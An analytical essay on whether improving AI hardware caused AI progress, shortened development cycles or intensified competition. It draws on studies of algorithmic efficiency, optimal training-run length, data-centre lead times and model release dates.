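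Sutton gives four examples. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. Computer Go had a similar breakthrough about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to neural networks that learn what to look for.

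Sutton chose these successes afterwards, so they cannot show how often heavy computation fails. They also show that cheap computing was not enough. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, used chips designed for chess. If the cost of computing halved every two years, it fell about a thousandfold in the 20 years before programs mastered Go, but Go programs also needed a way to learn which positions were good. Sutton's examples support the claim that methods able to use more computation tend to win, but researchers still had to invent those methods.

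### AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, is the best-known case of an old idea that succeeded on new hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet's top five guesses omitted the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

AlexNet's main methods were more than 20 years old. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole picture, and it learned by backpropagation, a way of calculating how to adjust each number in the network to reduce its errors. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates convolutional networks to 1982 and their combination with backpropagation to 1989. The Toronto team added newer techniques, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during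 training so that it does not just memorise the pictures. They also had 1.2 million labelled training images from ImageNet, which did not exist before 2009.

The team trained AlexNet in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, made for video games and priced at about $500 each. The table gives estimates of how long the same run would have taken on other machines if they had achieved the same share of their peak speed.

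| Hardware | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards | 3.2 | 5.5 days |
| One fast desktop processor of 2012 | 0.22 | 11 weeks |
| One fast desktop processor of 2002 | 0.012 | 4 years |
| Earth Simulator, the top supercomputer of 2002 | 41 | 10 hours |

Someone with a supercomputer could therefore have done the run in 2002, but a university team with ordinary computers could not. Developing a network also takes many attempts, and twenty runs of this size would take 110 days on the two graphics cards and 80 years on the 2002 desktop. Ten years of progress in ordinary processors multiplied the speed of the run by about 19, and switching to the two graphics cards multiplied it by another 14.

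Better methods could have replaced much of the increase in computing power. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. With 2019 methods and the same pictures, the 2002 desktop could have finished training in about 33 days, if it had enough memory. But researchers developed those methods by running experiments on GPUs, so the better methods were partly a result of the better hardware.

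### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that hardware also determines which ideas researchers pursue. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks were held back for decades because they depend on matrix multiplication, which the CPUs of the time did badly, while programming languages such as LISP suited the logical rules of rival approaches.

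GPUs let researchers train neural networks with far fewer processors. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker argues that Moore's law helped delay neural networks by weakening the case for specialized chips. Developing a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Suppose engineers in the 1990s started a three-year project to build a neural-network chip ten times as fast as the ordinary processors then available, while ordinary processors were doubling in speed every 18 months. At launch, the new chip would be only 2.5 times as fast as ordinary processors, and two years later it would have no advantage. If ordinary processors doubled in speed only every four years, the chip would start with a sixfold lead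 and keep some of it for ten years.

Cheap general-purpose processors made specialised ones a bad investment, and several early neural-network chips failed because they lacked a large market. GPUs avoided this problem because people who played video games paid for their development. Specialised AI chips became more attractive to investors once general-purpose processors began to improve more slowly.

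Hooker warns that specialised chips may now hold back other ideas. Her example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are built for matrix multiplication.

Sutton and Hooker agree that methods suited to the available computing tend to win, but they disagree about whether those methods are inherently better. To settle this, someone would have to build equally good chips for the losing methods and compare the results. Hooker concedes that this is hard to test, and a poor result for capsule networks on GPUs does not show that they would have beaten other networks on chips designed for them. Her evidence that hardware affects when a method succeeds is stronger, because neural networks changed little between the 16,000-core experiment and the four-GPU one, while the cost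 of using them fell sharply.

### How fast have methods improved?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If this efficiency triples each year, a developer needs a third as much compute to match last year's model. Many estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data.

For several years the standard estimate was about threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives that estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, based on updated data. Newer estimates differ even more, mainly because researchers measure different things.

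The highest estimates come from comparing released models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels. This measures how quickly developers can catch up to a level someone else has already reached, sometimes by training on a stronger model's output. The 60-fold figure also depends on subjective weights for the levels.

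*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar comparison to check its main results, but calls the method "quite unreliable". For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a monthly trend would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by an implausible 244 million-fold a year (5^12).

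In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fitted a statistical model to data on 809 language models to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. They found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. They also found that some developers were far more efficient than others, a difference that can look like progress over time in estimates based on release dates alone.

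The lowest estimates come from training models under controlled conditions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Using the newest data and designs together reduced it about 15-fold, not the 44-fold expected if the two gains were independent, so the gains partly overlap.

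In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach compared the original 2019 methods with the results of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest rules fix the training data, the approximate size of the model and the accuracy it must reach.

| Estimate | What it covers | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, designs and data | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
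| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6-fold | not given |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods in released models | about 3.5-fold | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Released models, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI | All training, an informed guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | not given |

The narrow range for the first estimate reflects only random variation between training runs, not the larger uncertainty about whether results from small models hold for large ones. The experiments also leave out post-training, when developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI's figure, a guess by its researcher Anson Ho with an 80 per cent interval, includes post-training, but there is little public data on it. Several-fold progress a year is plausible for AI as a whole, but the exact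 rate is uncertain.

### Methods that need scale

Some methods save more compute the more a developer uses, because they change how fast a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as training compute C rises. The loss exceeds some minimum by an amount roughly proportional to C^(−b), where b depends on the method.

Suppose that b is 0.08 for an old method and 0.10 for a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.25, because 0.10 ÷ 0.08 = 1.25. The new method's advantage is the ratio of the old method's compute to its own, which is proportional to C^0.25. Every 10,000-fold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by ten. If b were the same for both methods, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

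Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of language model at different scales. An LSTM, the older kind, processes text one word at a time. A transformer, introduced in 2017, can process all the words in a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most later changes to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

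Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain from new methods of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold. Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain over ten years, so developers of small models may have gained more from chips than from new methods.

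Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a steady rate of algorithmic progress can come from a single invention, rather than a stream of them, if that invention's advantage keeps growing with compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of recent transformers appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs as developers use more compute, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over a simpler transformer.

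The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the result by about five orders of magnitude. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers altered the estimated difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, but better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Their contest data show no strong dependence on scale, but they cover only small models and no change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers.

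There may also be a selection effect, because researchers who expected more compute every year had reason to prefer methods that would benefit from it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more ways to improve small models. Evidence that past progress needed scale therefore does not prove that progress would have stopped without it.

### Experiments need compute too

Developers need compute to find out whether a new method works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change to the main training stage on a "scaling ladder", a series of training runs of increasing size. The developers accept a change only if it reliably saves compute across these sizes. If the tests for one change use 1 per cent as much compute as the final run, testing 100 changes uses as much as the final run.

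Relying only on small tests is risky because a method that helps a small model can stop helping a larger one, as *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes. Conversely, a method that looks unimpressive in a small test may be very valuable at a scale that only a few companies can afford. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of compute for experiments among the things that could slow algorithmic progress, even if AI systems did much of the research.

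Newer model designs also let developers use more compute, and Patel and Han think this was the designs' main value. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many inventions solved these problems without reducing the compute needed for a small model. Without these inventions, developers could have bought more chips but could not have used them all to train one model.

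In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could speed itself up with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. It did so in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the rate of algorithmic progress was the largest source of uncertainty. But his model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If new methods improve AI only with ever larger training runs, the true chance is lower.

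### Caused or permitted?

Comparing the cost of the same result in different years is one way to estimate how much cheaper computing contributed. Gundlach estimates that OpenAI spent up to $50,000 in 2019 to train the largest version of its GPT-2 language model. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672, about a 74th of the cost. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to better data and training choices, which leaves about 2.5 for fuller use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 53 per cent of the saving. The estimate is rough because some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

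Hardware's direct share of the growth is smaller for the most advanced models, because developers also spend much more on each one. The table combines fivefold annual growth in training compute and a 49 per cent annual improvement in price-performance with three possible rates of algorithmic progress, and divides the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Cheaper hardware | Mostly higher spending | Better methods and data |
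|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger role, attributing 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to it. They do not separate the effect of cheaper hardware from that of higher spending. They also compare Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 and report that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years. Growth of fivefold a year would have produced only a 25-fold increase. They start from Llama 2 even though GPT-4 was already available and had used far more compute, so they probably overstate compute's share of recent progress.

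All these divisions assume that each factor would have contributed the same amount without the others. That assumption clearly fails for the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, new methods would have cut the compute needed 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, and the remaining 168-fold gain appeared only because developers used far more compute. Neither the methods nor the compute would have produced that gain alone, so there is no correct way to split it between them.

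Estimating how long an advance would have been delayed without better hardware is easier than deciding whether hardware caused it. If ordinary processors had kept improving at their 2002–2012 pace, a single processor would have matched AlexNet's two GPUs in about 2021. A rich company could have reached that computing power much sooner by linking many processors together, as Google did for its cat experiment. Cheap GPUs are therefore probably why the breakthrough came in 2012 and from a small university team. They made the breakthrough possible but did not cause it by themselves, since it also needed the labelled pictures and researchers who still believed in neural networks.

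## Has improving hardware shortened AI development cycles?

Faster hardware has greatly shortened the time a given AI calculation takes. But developers have used it to attempt larger calculations, so the biggest training runs last longer than they did in 2020, and their data centres take longer to build. New models appear more often, but hardware is only part of the reason.

### When it pays to wait for a faster computer

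If computers are improving quickly, someone who waits for a better one may finish a long calculation before someone who starts at once. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper of 1999, worked out when waiting pays. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on today's computers. Someone who waits s months and then buys a new computer finishes after

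s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

The first term grows with the wait, while the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

1 − N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0.

Solving for s gives the best wait:

s = (18 / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / 18).

This is positive only if N is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter calculation will finish soonest if it is started immediately. Looking at a single month gives the same threshold. Computers improve by about 3.85 per cent a month, so a month's delay cuts the running time by about 3.85 per cent, which is more than a month only if the calculation takes longer than about 26 months.

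If a calculation would take 41.2 months on today's computer, the best plan is to wait a year and run it on a newer one. The calculation then takes 26 months and finishes 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. For a calculation that would take ten years, the best wait is about 40 months, which reduces the total time, including the wait, from 120 months to 66.

*Simulations* (Frenkel, 2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation in chemistry and physics, presents the same calculation as a race between two research groups. One starts now on the best computer available, and the other waits for a faster one. The first group wins if its computation takes less than 2.17 years, again 26 months. Frenkel calls the calculation very oversimplified, partly because it assumes that the first group never upgrades its computer.

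The longest calculation worth starting now, rather than waiting for better hardware, takes 1.44 times (1 / ln 2) the doubling time of hardware, so faster progress in hardware shortens this threshold. The price-performance of AI chips doubles about every 1.7 years, which puts the threshold at about two and a half years. Training runs last only months, so better chips alone give developers no reason to delay them.

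### The longest training run

AI developers also expect better methods, and they often want to finish by a certain date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who must finish training a model by a deadline T and wants as much compute per dollar as possible. The developer buys chips at time S and uses them until the deadline. If price-performance improves at a constant rate g, then

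compute per dollar ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to S is zero:

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0.

The best duration, T − S, is therefore 1/g. A developer who trains longer than this will have less compute at the deadline than a rival who spends the same money later on better chips.

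In this formula, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If methods improve too, and a developer has to settle on a method at the start, the two rates add. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold. The table shows the result for both kinds of progress combined and for each on its own.

| What improves | g per year | Best duration |
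|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | ln 1.35 = 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| Algorithms only | ln 3 = 1.10 | 10.9 months |
| Both | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Even in theory, better hardware shortens the optimal training run by only about two months, from 10.9 to 8.6. Under the newer estimate that price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, the optimum falls only to 8.0 months.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, and it is poorly known. Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the 8.6-month figure. If algorithms improved only 1.57-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the previous section, the best duration would be 16 months, and if they improved tenfold a year, it would be less than five months.

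A developer also loses little if a run is somewhat shorter or longer than the best duration. With g at 1.40, a run of 6 or 12 months gives 94 per cent as much useful compute per dollar as one of 8.6 months. A three-month run gives 67 per cent as much, and a two-year run gives 46 per cent.

A developer who expects a larger budget next year has another reason to delay starting a training run. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues found that better hardware and growing budgets together gave a best duration of 9.1 months, assuming the developer cannot add chips during a run. If it can add them, it can spend the extra money when it arrives instead of waiting for it, and the best duration returns to 3.6 years, their figure for hardware alone.

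In May 2026 they added a case in which developers can add chips during a training run but must keep the same training method. The best duration is then 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years (about 14 months) if budgets do not grow. Growing budgets shorten the best run because much of the money arrives after the run has started, and the chips bought with it must use the older method.

### Do developers choose durations this way?

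Researchers who tested the model on 95 past training runs concluded that developers do not balance better chips against more training time. The longest run lasted six months, consistent with all but the strictest version of the limit on run length. But if developers were making this tradeoff, longer runs should have used older, less cost-effective chips. Within individual years, the data showed this pattern only in 2016, for which there were just four runs. The average run used a GPU that had been on sale for two and a half years, even though the best available GPU offered roughly twice as much performance per dollar.

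The critics also questioned two of the model's assumptions. Chip performance does not rise smoothly, because manufacturers release new generations only every year or two. A developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chips. The model also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one training run, although their owner can use them for the next model or rent them out. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and train briefly on an enormous number of them. But no company can rent that many, and a training run cannot be divided among chips without limit.

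A researcher at Epoch AI replied that the argument still sets a plausible upper limit of about a year on training runs, but accepted that developers use other criteria to decide how long to train. They mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the argument can rule out a three-year training run but does not explain why a particular run lasted three months.

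### Larger runs take longer

Training runs at the frontier have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years. It found slower growth, 1.2-fold a year, among notable models of all kinds since 2010.

If the recent trend continues, frontier training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027 (interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Developers would then gain little from longer runs. To keep training compute growing at the same pace, they would have to add chips more quickly, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters.

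By contrast, the time needed for a training run of fixed size has fallen. GPT-3 is a convenient example because its size is known and the industry has used it as a benchmark.

| Year | Hardware | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's original system | two weeks |
| 2023 | 3,584 Nvidia H100s | about two days |
| 2025 | xAI's Colossus | under two hours |

The middle figure is extrapolated from a shortened version of the training, which Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave completed in just under 11 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum. By one estimate, the whole run would take about two days. Epoch AI calculated the last figure.

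Going from two weeks to two hours is a 168-fold reduction, and most of it came from using more chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, the performance of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years. The remaining factor of about 16 has to come from larger systems and from using them more fully.

Developers used these gains to train larger models instead of training models of the same size in less time. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's in a month. GPT-4's own training run took 90 to 100 days, in which time Fairwater could complete about 70. A company could train a model of GPT-4's size there in little more than a day, but that model would no longer be at the frontier.

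Small experiments better support the claim that hardware shortens development. An experiment with one-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute would take about 20 minutes if it could use the whole Fairwater site, so researchers could try an idea and see the result the same morning. Lee expects larger data centres to increase both the number and the scale of experiments. Larger experiments would reduce any time saved, and developers want to test methods at sizes close to that of the final model. If each test uses 1 per cent of the final run's compute on the same machines, it takes 1 per cent as long, so tests would take longer as final runs get longer.

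### How often do new chips arrive?

Nvidia introduced new designs for its data-centre GPUs in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In 2024 it announced that it would move to a yearly schedule, and the B300 followed in 2025. The B300 is an improved version of the 2024 Blackwell design, and Nvidia's roadmap put the next new design, Rubin, in 2026. The yearly schedule would therefore add an upgrade between new designs without shortening their two-year development cycle.

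More frequent chip releases also do not necessarily mean faster progress. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 1.4 times as fast as the B200 when neither chip skips zeros. Two yearly gains of that size roughly double performance, which is the same pace as one doubling every two years. A yearly schedule does help developers who are ready to buy in the year when they would otherwise have to choose between an ageing chip and a long wait.

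AI tools could eventually shorten chip design. Google has used machine learning since 2020 to help arrange the main blocks of its TPUs, and in 2021 its researchers reported that their program could produce a layout in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Other researchers dispute whether it does better than existing design software. Even if Google is right, layout is only one part of a project that typically takes two to three years and also includes designing and checking the circuits, having the first chips made, and correcting any faults.

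### Building data centres

In 2010 a researcher could train a leading AI model with little more than a few graphics cards, but today's largest models require a purpose-built data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the size of a developer's investment affects the time between planning a project and using its computing power.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
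|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Some companies have been much faster; xAI, for example, built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. But the estimate for a new chip factory may be too low for the United States, where environmental reviews alone took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018.

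Better hardware shortens the lead time for a fixed amount of computing power because it lowers the investment required. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, a $10 billion system costs about $3 billion three years later. According to the table, a developer could then have it in one to two years instead of two to three. Frontier developers do not get this benefit because they want the larger system that $10 billion then buys.

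Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction times in Epoch AI's database range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will take about two years and $32 billion to build and equip, and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the system that trained GPT-4.

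These times are optimistic for two reasons. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, which leaves out much of the time spent finding land and arranging a power supply, and many of the completion dates are forecasts. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five gigawatt sites were due to open during 2026. xAI aimed to bring the quickest of these, Colossus 2, to that size in 12 months. In November, Epoch AI still described the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, so some of those dates had probably slipped.

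Smaller projects are delayed too. SynMax, a company that sells data on construction, counted nearly 600 data-centre projects that were once due to open in 2026, with a combined capacity of more than 30 gigawatts. It now expects about 200 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, to open that year. SynMax has an interest in stressing how unreliable announced dates are, and its count has not been independently checked.

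Longer lead times delay each new system, but they do not necessarily slow growth. If every data centre took two years to build, a company could still open a larger one every year by starting each one before finishing the last. Epoch AI nonetheless expects growth to slow, because it assumes investors will want to see what one system earns before they pay for another ten times as large. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

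Investors have so far been less patient than this argument assumes. Five companies committed to gigawatt sites before any of them had seen how much one could earn. The record for computing power in a single data centre has also kept doubling every seven months since 2024. The argument may still hold for the next step, since few companies can finance several projects of $100 billion or more at once.

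### Why do new models appear more often?

Training runs and construction now take longer, but leading models replace one another much faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score for each language model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

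A seven-week lead doesn't mean that any company develops a model in seven weeks, because the length of a lead also depends on how many companies are competing. If one company releases a leading model every eight months, each model leads for eight months. If four equally good companies each do so at evenly spaced times, each model leads for two months, even though no company is working faster. GPT-4 had few serious rivals in 2023, so part of the change since then is due to other companies catching up.

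Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 Pro at 150.5, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 two months earlier, and the uncertainty interval around each score is nine or ten points wide. The Decoder notes that the steps between leaders have become both smaller and more frequent.

Individual companies do release models quickly, however. The table shows the main GPT-5 models in Epoch AI's data.

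| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.6 |

The average gap is 52 days. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in just over a year, an average of 74 days apart. Gaps of four weeks are much shorter than the three months it took to train GPT-4. The simplest explanation for many of these releases is that they were updates to an existing model, since a developer can repeat post-training without repeating the initial training. The dates do not prove this, because companies can train several models at once.

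The gaps between whole-numbered versions have changed much less. OpenAI took nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is weak evidence because version numbers are partly a marketing choice, but it fits the idea that companies have added updates between major releases more than they have sped up the releases themselves.

The faster releases also do not seem to come from larger initial training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, about 3.3 times its estimate for GPT-4, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If OpenAI had kept up with the industry's fivefold annual growth in training compute, GPT-5 would have used nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4.

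Models have appeared more often and have also improved faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, shows a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI separately finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

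The timing of the acceleration fits reasoning models better than hardware, though this does not prove that reasoning models caused it. Price-performance was nearly flat from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, so chips did not suddenly improve before the pace changed. Hardware did contribute indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts and reasoning models use more compute for every answer. Both would have been less practical on the chips of 2020.

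AI-written code probably became important too late to have started the acceleration, because coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. It could help sustain the pace, since agents can write software for experiments and fix faults in training systems. They save less time when researchers are waiting for chips to finish a calculation or builders to finish a data centre.

Commercial rivalry fits the release dates better than improving hardware does. A company with no close competitor can wait until it has a large improvement to release, but one that expects to lose first place within weeks has reason to release a small improvement as soon as it is ready. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day, 5 February 2026, with scores only 0.3 points apart, and no advance in hardware would lead two companies to choose the same date.

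## Does improving hardware intensify competition between AI developers?

Improving hardware lets more developers reach a given level of AI capability, and it gives chip owners a reason to recover their investment quickly. But it helps the richest developers as well as those behind them, and spending on AI chips has not grown fastest when chips improved fastest. Expected demand, investors' money and long delivery times better explain the recent rush to build than falling hardware costs do.

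### Followers and leaders both move forward

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper compute. Under the access effect, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, a developer with the same money reaches a higher level. They write the relationship as a chain of two conversions:

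performance = A(H(investment)).

H measures how many computing operations a dollar buys, and A measures how much performance those operations yield. Better chips raise H and better methods raise A, and either change produces both effects at once. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion a year on training and a small one spends $10 million. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent and methods become three times as efficient each year, each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much useful compute as the year before. In the table, one unit is the small developer's compute at the start.

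| Years from the start | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 450 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 89 | 8,900 |

The small developer reaches the large one's starting point after 3.1 years, but by then the large developer has 100 times as much compute. If methods improved and hardware did not, reaching that point would take 4.2 years. Better chips therefore shorten the period when only the leader has a capability by about a year, but they do not reduce its advantage at any given time.

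In practice, leading developers also raise their budgets. If the large developer's spending grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with the cost of training frontier models, and the small developer's stayed the same, the small developer would need 3.1 years to match the leader's first model and 3.9 years to match the next year's model. It would fall further behind even as its own capabilities grew.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a limited effect on competition in many markets, with smaller companies specialising in fields such as finance or coding. They name some exceptions. Followers can catch up where extra performance stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. In financial trading, by contrast, a tiny lead can be worth a great deal because firms profit by being faster than their rivals. If customers have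 built their work around a leader's products, they may also stay after it loses its technical advantage.

The model's curves are conceptual rather than based on data. The model also explains little about rivalry between companies with similar budgets, which accounts for most of the competition at the frontier. Cheaper chips help these companies equally and so do not explain why the lead has recently changed hands every few weeks.

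### Falling prices and open models

The price of using AI has fallen quickly, as the access effect predicts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that companies charged for running language models between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, so a model that was cheap per token but reasoned at great length did not look cheaper than it was. They then fitted

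log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time for a fixed score.

For models that offered the best available combination of price and score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores and 1.7-fold at the lowest. The results for software engineering were so uncertain that they were consistent with no progress.

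If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, they account for only 17 to 25 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in AI prices. Better methods probably account for much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that competition lowered some prices, because closed models in one range of scores suddenly became cheaper and open ones did not. If so, falling prices are partly a result of competition, so they are weak evidence that cheaper hardware caused it. Falling prices can still increase competition. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, observes that customers have little reason to commit to one supplier when prices fall so fast.

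The same data show the performance effect. Developers used the savings to offer larger models that reasoned for longer, so the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, reaching thousands of dollars for some models.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the leading models by only a few months, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who cite research from 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 also gained many more users in early 2026.

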